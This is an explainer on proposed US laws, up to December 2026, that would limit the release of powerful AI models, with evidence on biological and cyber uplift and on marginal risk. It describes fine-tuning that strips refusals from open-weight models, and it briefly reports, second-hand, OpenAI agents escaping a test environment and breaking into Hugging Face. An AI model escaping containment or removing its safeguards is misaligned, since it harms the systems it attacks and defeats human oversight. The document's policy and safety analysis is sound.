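# Controls on AI proliferation in proposed US legislation: limiting the release and spread of powerful models

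## How powerful AI models spread, and what US lawmakers have proposed

Proliferation controls on artificial intelligence are legal limits on releasing, transferring or copying powerful AI models. The term comes from arms control, where proliferation means the spread of weapons to states that did not have them. In AI, it means the spread of a powerful model, or its capabilities, to more holders and users. Members of the US Congress have proposed such limits since 2023. By early December 2026 none had become law, but several competing bills and drafts were under discussion. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged two that appeared that week to be the most comprehensive so far in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Most of the proposals cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models above a legal threshold, most often 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training.

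### Weights, access and release

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, software runs the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the gap. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. But the finished weights are ordinary computer files that cost almost nothing to copy compared with the cost of producing them, and much of the argument about proliferation rests on that difference. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run or modify the model without the developer's consent or knowledge.

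Hosted access lets customers use a model without receiving its weights. A customer types a question into a website, or a program sends a request through the developer's interface, and the developer's servers run the model and return only the answer. The developer can therefore log requests, refuse some of them, close an account or take the whole model offline. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Such a suspension works only while the weights are on servers that the company or its business partners control.

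An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the code and training data. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patient records elsewhere, and a university can study the model's internal workings. The developer can later take down the download page, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

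Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It takes a small fraction of the computing used in the original training and adjusts the model's weights for a particular task, such as drafting contracts. It can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a hosted service and can inspect the examples a customer supplies, but a person who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model without that check.

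### Five routes by which a capability spreads

Publishing a model's weights spreads it furthest, because everyone who receives them can pass on copies. A licence or mandatory test before release suits this case, because any later order would come after copies had already spread.

With hosted access, millions of people may use a model while it stays in one place. Some may want help with a crime, but every user needs the developer's continuing permission. Conditions on deployment, such as customer checks and a duty to withdraw a dangerous model, address this route.

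Stealing a model's weights gives an intruder or a disloyal employee everything an open-weight release would, possibly without anyone noticing. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote after the November 2026 elections that it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing weights from US companies. He cited no particular theft, so his remark is better evidence of concern about theft than of theft itself. Security requirements on developers, backed by criminal law, are the control for theft.

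Distillation doesn't require access to a model's weights. A rival sends a hosted model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The new model gains some of the original's abilities more cheaply than if the rival had developed them from scratch. Limits on who may query a model, and how much, address distillation.

Another developer may also develop the same capability independently, with its own researchers, data and chips. Restrictions on releasing existing models do not affect this. Governments try to slow such development with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment or, at home, with limits on training.

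One route can lead to another. A thief can post stolen weights for anyone to download, and the maker of a distilled model can publish it. This is why a bill about laboratory testing and a bill about chip sales can both affect proliferation, even though they have different sponsors and go to different committees.

### The terms that the bills use

Sponsors and reporters seldom describe these proposals with the word "proliferation". They most often use "deployment" instead, which broadly means making a model available to others, though each bill has its own definition. The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would bar developers from deploying advanced systems until those systems meet the criteria of a federal testing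 programme, according to PYMNTS. The definition of deployment can determine which systems a bill covers. The SAFE AI Act, one of the December 2026 texts, covers models that a company deploys only internally, according to Hashim and colleagues. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that a company offers to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

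Other proposals rely on licensing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Bills about China focus on export controls. The China Technology Transfer Control Act, for example, would direct the president to control exports of certain technology, including AI, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

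The bill closest in substance to arms control comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing "artificial superintelligence", roughly a system that outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The ban on acquiring puts a duty on the recipient as well as the supplier, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

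### The proposals from 2023 to December 2026

Congressional proposals come in several forms, though news coverage often calls all of them bills. A framework sets out principles without legal text. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is a framework, despite its name. It would require AI companies to obtain public charters but does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) pointed out. A discussion draft is worded like a statute but has no official standing, and its drafters circulate it for comment before formal introduction. An introduced bill has a number and goes to one or more committees. A committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on it. Most bills never leave committee. Those that do must pass the House and the Senate in identical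 form before the president signs or vetoes them.

The Great American AI Act shows how slowly legislation can move. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft. They split it up because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Eleven of the pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules for frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces might be combined into one bill for a floor vote in December.

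All of these bills will lapse unless they become law before the present Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. A sponsor may reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, one month before the present Congress ends, in a release that Targeted News Service carried.

The table lists the main federal proposals related to the release or spread of powerful models. D stands for Democrat, R for Republican and I for independent.

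| Date | Proposal | Sponsors | Form | Main control | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act | Sens. Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | Framework | Licences from an independent oversight body | No bill in that form |
| Nov 2023 | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Sens. Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Introduced bill | Reporting and certification for high-risk systems | Lapsed January 2025; under revision in 2026 |
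| May 2024 | ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315) | Rep. McCaul (R) and others | Introduced bill | Authority to control exports of AI systems | Lapsed January 2025 |
| Dec 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Sens. Romney (R), Reed (D) and others | Introduced bill | Federal safety review before deployment | Lapsed January 2025 |
| Jan 2025 | Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act (S. 321) | Sen. Hawley (R) | Introduced bill | Ban on advancing AI capabilities in China | Not enacted |
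| Sept 2025 | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced bill | Energy Department testing before deployment | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Dec 2025 | AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Rep. Mast (R) | Introduced bill | Limits on chip exports | Revised text proposed for the defence bill |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Discussion draft | Safety plans and outside audits | Split into separate bills |
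| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Introduced bill | Outside audits; power to suspend development | In committee; Trahan has a revised version |
| July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Reps. Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Introduced bill | Halt orders from Homeland Security | House Homeland Security Committee |
| Sept 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Sens. Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Working draft | Duty of care; power to block models | Not introduced at last report, in September |
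| Sept 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Sen. Sanders (I), Rep. Casar (D) | Introduced bill | Permanent ban; approval for other advanced models | In committee |
| Oct 2026 | National AI Charter Act | Rep. Jayapal (D) | Framework | Company charters; approval of high-risk systems | Not introduced |
| Nov–Dec 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Outline, then discussion draft | Government testing; power to block release | Draft text out on 2 December |
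| Dec 2026 | MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | Introduced bill | Licence before release | Announced 3 December |

Some of these entries rest on partial reporting. Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz were reworking the 2023 bill in September 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, and the description of their draft here relies on press accounts. The revised FRONTIER Act is also unsettled. Trahan issued a section-by-section summary on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast noted a week later that bill text had not followed. By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues were nonetheless treating the revision as one of three serious frontier bills. Obernolte had not formally joined it.

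Proposals to license powerful AI models have returned after a period out of favour. OpenAI publicly supported licensing such models around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The federal government then turned against AI regulation and opposed state efforts to impose it. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who does the testing and whether approval is required before release.

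Companies have also circulated their own proposals. Politico reported in October that Anthropic had privately pitched a draft bill to lawmakers. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that included government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Neither proposal has formal standing in Congress unless a member introduces it.

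### Votes, the veto and state law

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. A simple majority can pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most legislation indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so a bill that every Democrat supported would still need four Republican votes.

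Those four may well exist. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes, and counts the Republicans Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among the senators who have led on the issue. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were already pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill.

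President Donald Trump is the larger obstacle. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and he has encouraged what he calls "self-policing" by the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all vote. On the new numbers, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat supported it. Wiblin expects an override to be very hard at present levels of concern, unless the sponsors weaken the rules.

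The administration does, however, accept some controls on release. It forced the suspension of Anthropic's models in June, and its "SI Force", a White House body on superintelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. That leaves some room for compromise, but a president who can act case by case has little reason to accept a law that binds him as well as the companies.

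Congress could attach a narrower measure to a bill that the president needs, usually the annual defence bill. In November lawmakers circulated chip-export language for that bill, including a revised AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues. Export controls therefore look closer to becoming law than any licence or release test. They would slow independent AI development in China but would not settle what US companies may publish.

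Supporters of federal rules have been most divided over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal "floor" sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a "ceiling" stops them from going further. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to put preemption in the defence bill also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts. As a compromise, the Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from legislating on how developers build models, but still let them regulate how people use those models.

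Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who backed that draft, defended it as a remedy for "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Unions and advocacy groups answered that states had acted while Congress stalled. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because its preemption was so broad. His argument is especially strong for rules on release, because a state that had lost its power over how developers build models could not fill the gap if the federal rules proved weak or Congress let them expire.

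By December, the House sponsors had moved much closer to treating federal standards as a floor that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting, while Trahan's revision would displace only weaker state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Senate negotiators were moving in the opposite direction in September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described their draft as pairing the power to block models with an override of state AI laws. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House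 Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.

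## The case for limiting distribution, and the evidence for it

Proponents of restricting who receives a powerful model argue that some models give real help to a person planning a biological attack or a cyberattack, and that each additional holder raises the chance of misuse. They add that once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. They conclude that governments should limit release until defences against those attacks exist.

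The evidence for these claims is very good on recall and safeguards, good but changing fast on cyberattacks, and thin on biological weapons, where the largest laboratory trial found no clear effect. Even if every claim held, restricting one model would achieve little if equally capable models were already free to download. This is the problem of marginal risk, which shaped the US government's first official advice on open-weight models in 2024.

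### Help with biological weapons

Models were beating specialists on written biology tests by early 2025. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that models also outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols. But making a biological weapon takes skilled work with living material, and written tests don't measure whether a novice could do that work.

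*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of that question. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

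The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a gap that just missed statistical significance. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their success.

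Too few people finished for the trial to establish whether AI helped. Its designers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The result is evidence against a very large effect, but a moderate one remains possible.

Hong and colleagues warn that the study is also a poor guide to the worst case. The participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. They rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models frequently proposed wrong DNA sequences and reagents. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND later analysed the transcripts and found frequent wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. This matters for policy because developers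 can correct wrong advice in the next model, so it is a less lasting barrier than a novice's lack of practice at the bench. A trained biologist, who can spot a wrong answer, might also have gained more than these novices.

AI made a much larger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards.

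On this evidence, AI already helps novices with the desk work, and the laboratory work remains the main obstacle. But the models in the trial are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of newer ones. A law restricting release on biological grounds today would be a precaution against what the next models may do, since help in the laboratory is not yet proven.

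### Help with cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, because testers can watch a model carry out much of an attack itself. AISI gives models short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, and puts them into simulated company networks to see how far they get without help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

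GPT-5.5 is a closed model, meaning OpenAI keeps the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for open-weight models in July 2026. The strongest, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the leading closed models of four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated network where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, so the results are better evidence about poorly protected organisations than about banks or power companies.

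Events outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. By the autumn a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was available to download. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, puts it at the level of ability that had caused alarm in April, when Anthropic announced the closed model Claude Mythos. Rob Wiblin had said then that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals. After GLM-5.3 came out, Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that little had changed. He thought even an open release of Mythos would have accelerated existing risks without a sudden jump. Critical software vulnerabilities then surged, in what became known as "Black October". On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it.

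Both sides can find support in these events. Lambert reports that the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in the Firefox browser. He adds that finding such a flaw is only one stage of a successful attack. The October surge is also ambiguous, because defenders disclose flaws to fix them and it is hard to tell what share of the surge open-weight models caused.

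The absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models is only weak evidence of safety, because models this capable have been free to download for only a few months. *Beyond the Binary* warned in February 2026 that this absence is not evidence of safety, which slightly overstates the point.

### More holders, and no recall

One argument for limiting distribution is that each additional holder of a model raises the risk of misuse. If each holder independently has the same small probability *p* of misusing the model, the probability that at least one of *n* holders does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, that probability is about 0.1% with a thousand holders and about 63% with a million.

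The risk of distributing a model depends greatly on who receives it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and focuses its concern on highly motivated malicious actors. Ten more universities with a copy would add very little risk, but one more criminal group might add a lot. Publishing the model makes it available to all of them, whereas a developer that offers only hosted access can try to exclude the criminal group.

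Some of the added holders of a model are defenders, who can reduce the expected harm. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not access sufficiently capable frontier ones, according to Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j. His account, in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, is second-hand. If it is right, restricting a model can leave a victim worse equipped than the attacker. The formula omits this effect, which matters especially for hacking because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws.

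The strongest argument for limiting distribution is that an open-weight release cannot be reversed. AISI describes such a release of a model with dangerous capabilities as creating "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The developer permanently gives up the controls that hosted access allows.

The argument is that a government can later lift a restriction on a model that turns out to be harmless, with only a delay as the result, but cannot reverse the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous. This difference favours waiting when the facts are uncertain but likely to become clearer within months.

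Taken alone, however, the argument would forbid publishing any model, since every release is permanent. It needs a threshold of danger above which release is restricted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises that opening the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed might hinder science or concentrate power.

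The danger posed by a released model can change, even though the file is permanent. A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to criminals as companies repair those flaws. A model can also become more dangerous after release, because later techniques can raise its performance well above what its developer advertised, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes. A developer therefore has to assess the whole range of versions that other people might make from its model, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

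Closed release is not fully reversible either. A company can shut off a hosted model, but it cannot take back answers users have saved or abilities a rival has acquired by distillation.

### Safeguards in open-weight models

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested how easily fine-tuning removes refusals from gpt-oss, the open-weight model the company released in August 2025. They brought refusals close to zero without harming the model's abilities. AISI did not need such fine-tuning for its 2026 cyber tests of open-weight models because safeguards barely hindered the work, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

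Publishing a model's weights also lets users bypass the developer's screening of requests. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote in a joint paper that such safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once users hold the weights. Users who download a model can add their own filters, as a hospital might, but criminals have no reason to do so.

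*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting weights leaves much of the problem in place, because customers can also weaken a closed model's safeguards through the fine-tuning services that many companies sell. Closed weights therefore do not guarantee safety, but they give a company more control, because it can still police or close its own fine-tuning service.

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. Most methods train a finished model to suppress what it knows, which usually leaves the knowledge recoverable. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They removed documents about dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) from the training data, which in the strictest version meant removing 8 to 9% of the documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion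 weights from scratch on the rest.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to train the missing biology back in, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier methods withstood.

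A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied with a question, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood a combination of attacks. They concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and suggest that attackers may find suitable expert material harder to obtain than computing power. Their models were far smaller than frontier models, and the tests used harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

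Filtering out only part of the training data on a dangerous subject seems to do little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it cut several biology datasets roughly in half, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. More thorough methods look more effective. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed a subject while the model learned everything else, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous material. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, their one-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much further training text as a model trained only with filtering.

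There are some signs that such methods could work on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more as models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights. It also describes a related technique that confines the dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model. A developer could then give trusted users the complete model and everyone else a version without that part. A law could restrict only the complete model.

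Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. Dangerous biology depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can leave those documents out. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss's failures at hacking tasks came mostly from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which developers are trying to fix for ordinary customers. As of November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still judged that ready-made safeguards typically fail across the full range of tampering. For now, lawmakers should assume that a determined user can get around any protection in a published model.

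### Marginal risk and the NTIA report

Marginal risk is the expected harm if a developer releases a model, minus the expected harm if it doesn't. A model might give dangerous advice and still have a marginal risk near zero, because people can already get the same advice from a library, a search engine or an earlier model. Marginal risk therefore depends on what the model is compared with. Almost any current model adds risk compared with what was available in 2022, but hardly any does compared with last week's best open-weight model.

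OpenAI's study of gpt-oss shows how a developer can measure how far an attacker could increase a model's dangerous capabilities. Wallace and colleagues acted as an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and hacking, and compared the result with other models.

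In biology, the altered model scored below OpenAI's closed o3 on every internal test but one, where it led by a single point. In outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web access. On most tests, the unaltered gpt-oss performed at or near the level of at least one existing open-weight model. In hacking, the altered model also scored below o3 and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

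According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model fell short of its "High" level. In biology, a model at that level could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and OpenAI published the weights.

OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the researchers call their results noisy. They did not give rival models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. That would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which strengthens their conclusion.

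Wallace and colleagues' more important warning is that small increases in risk can add up. If each developer's model scores only a few points above the best existing open-weight model, every release passes a test of marginal risk. After ten such releases, the total increase may be large, though no single developer caused much of it. They therefore recommend assessing absolute risk as well. This is a strong reason for a legislature not to make marginal risk the only test. A statute could require approval to publish any model above a fixed level of danger, whatever other models can already do.

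The US government's main attempt to apply the concept is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). This Commerce Department agency advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA asked whether open weights add risk beyond the general risks of AI (Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, 2024).

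NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, and advised the government not to restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time". A fact sheet from July 2024 limited the advice to "currently available systems". NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act if necessary, with restrictions on access among the possible actions. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond effectively.

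The report's date therefore matters when people cite it as a case against restriction. By AISI's measure, the best models of 2023 could do cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience. In 2025 models began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. In August 2025 gpt-oss made no progress in OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, and ten months later an open-weight model got about a third of the way through one of AISI's. The two organisations used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but open-weight models have clearly become more capable. NTIA's reasoning still holds, but its conclusion about the models of 2024 does not settle what to do about those of 2026.

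The later evidence also shows a timing problem in NTIA's plan. Monitoring works well when a government can still act on what it finds. *Beyond the Binary* warns that people may have already downloaded an open-weight model by the time anyone discovers it is dangerous. Testers therefore have to evaluate a model before its weights are published, using versions they have deliberately tried to make dangerous. Such testing was rare in 2026. As of August, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* had identified no frontier open-weight model except gpt-oss whose developer had reported these tests before release.

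### The comparison with nuclear weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds on the comparison with nuclear weapons that the word "proliferation" suggests. It proposes that the great powers deter one another from seizing sole control of advanced AI. Any state that tried would face sabotage from its rivals, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. States would also compete economically and militarily, and would keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from "rogue actors".

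The comparison holds best for producing frontier models. Few organisations can build these models, and governments can locate the chip factories and data centres needed to build them, much as they can locate uranium enrichment plants. Rival states also share an interest in keeping weapons from terrorists. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, during the Cold War.

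The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once a model's weights exist. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce, hard to make and possible to detect. Inspectors can weigh a state's stocks and check them against records, because any material the state gives away leaves its stockpile. A developer still has the weights after sharing them, and the recipient can make a thousand copies in a day at almost no cost, so no inspector could count them.

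Running a model requires hardware, but this limits the spread of models much less than the scarcity of uranium limits the spread of nuclear weapons. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Sabotage that destroyed a data centre might stop the training of a new model, but it would not affect copies on private computers around the world.

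Nuclear controls have also had decades to work because weapons material is still very hard to produce. In cyber tasks, by contrast, open-weight models currently match closed ones within months. The nuclear parallel supports controls on chips and on weights that have not yet left the developer, but it is little help with a model that is already public.

### How long a limit would have to last

The argument calls for limits only until defences exist, and how much limiting that requires depends on the threat. For hacking, a short delay can be valuable. Defenders who get a new model first can use it to find and repair flaws before criminals have anything similar, and AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as this kind of preparation time. Much of this time would be wasted if early access excluded companies in the position Rathle describes, or the volunteers who maintain widely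 used software.

Software companies can send out a repair overnight, but biological defences such as vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance can take years to develop and build up. Governments can, however, restrict access to physical materials. The US government recently imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA, according to an article in *Science* listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Such rules make it harder to act on a model's advice, whether the model is open or closed.

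Still, a restriction that stayed in place until there was good protection against engineered viruses could last many years, and other developers might publish equally capable models in the meantime. A law based on this argument would have to specify which defences count, who decides when they are ready, and what happens to the restriction if someone else releases a comparable model first.

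## Which models and companies the rules would cover

A law on releasing powerful models has to define "powerful" in terms that a company can apply before it finishes building one. Most of the proposals in Congress go by the amount of computing used in training, and several add tests of a company's size. That amount is easy to count in advance but only roughly indicates what a model can do. These tests can leave out open-weight models that fall below a computing threshold because they are efficient, or below a revenue threshold because they are free.

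### Five tests of coverage

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A cost test measures the dollar cost of that computing. A revenue test measures what a company or a single product earns, while a test of development spending also covers companies that have wealthy investors but few products to sell. A capability test measures what the finished model can do, such as whether it can break into a simulated company network.

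Only the last of these criteria measures danger directly. Compute and cost are proxies for it, while revenue mostly shows whether a company can afford audits and lawyers. Revenue is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding who should bear the heaviest duties, but a poor test of whether a model is dangerous enough to regulate at all.

The table compares the main proposals. "Not confirmed" means that a proposal may well contain a test of that kind.

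| Proposal | Compute or cost | Revenue or spending | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.5616 (December 2024) | More than 10^26 operations | None in the definition | Basis for recommending changes to the definition |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (July 2026) | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | None for the lowest tier; both revenue and spending for the two higher tiers | Not part of the coverage test |
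| FRONTIER Act, revised (November 2026) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | Not part of the coverage test |
| SAFE AI Act | Not confirmed; includes models that a company uses only internally | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| MONITOR Act | Not confirmed; applies to "advanced" models | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
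| Anthropic's draft bill | "Very large" models, in its June framework | Over $500 million a year from AI, or over $1 billion a year on AI research, in its June framework | Not confirmed |

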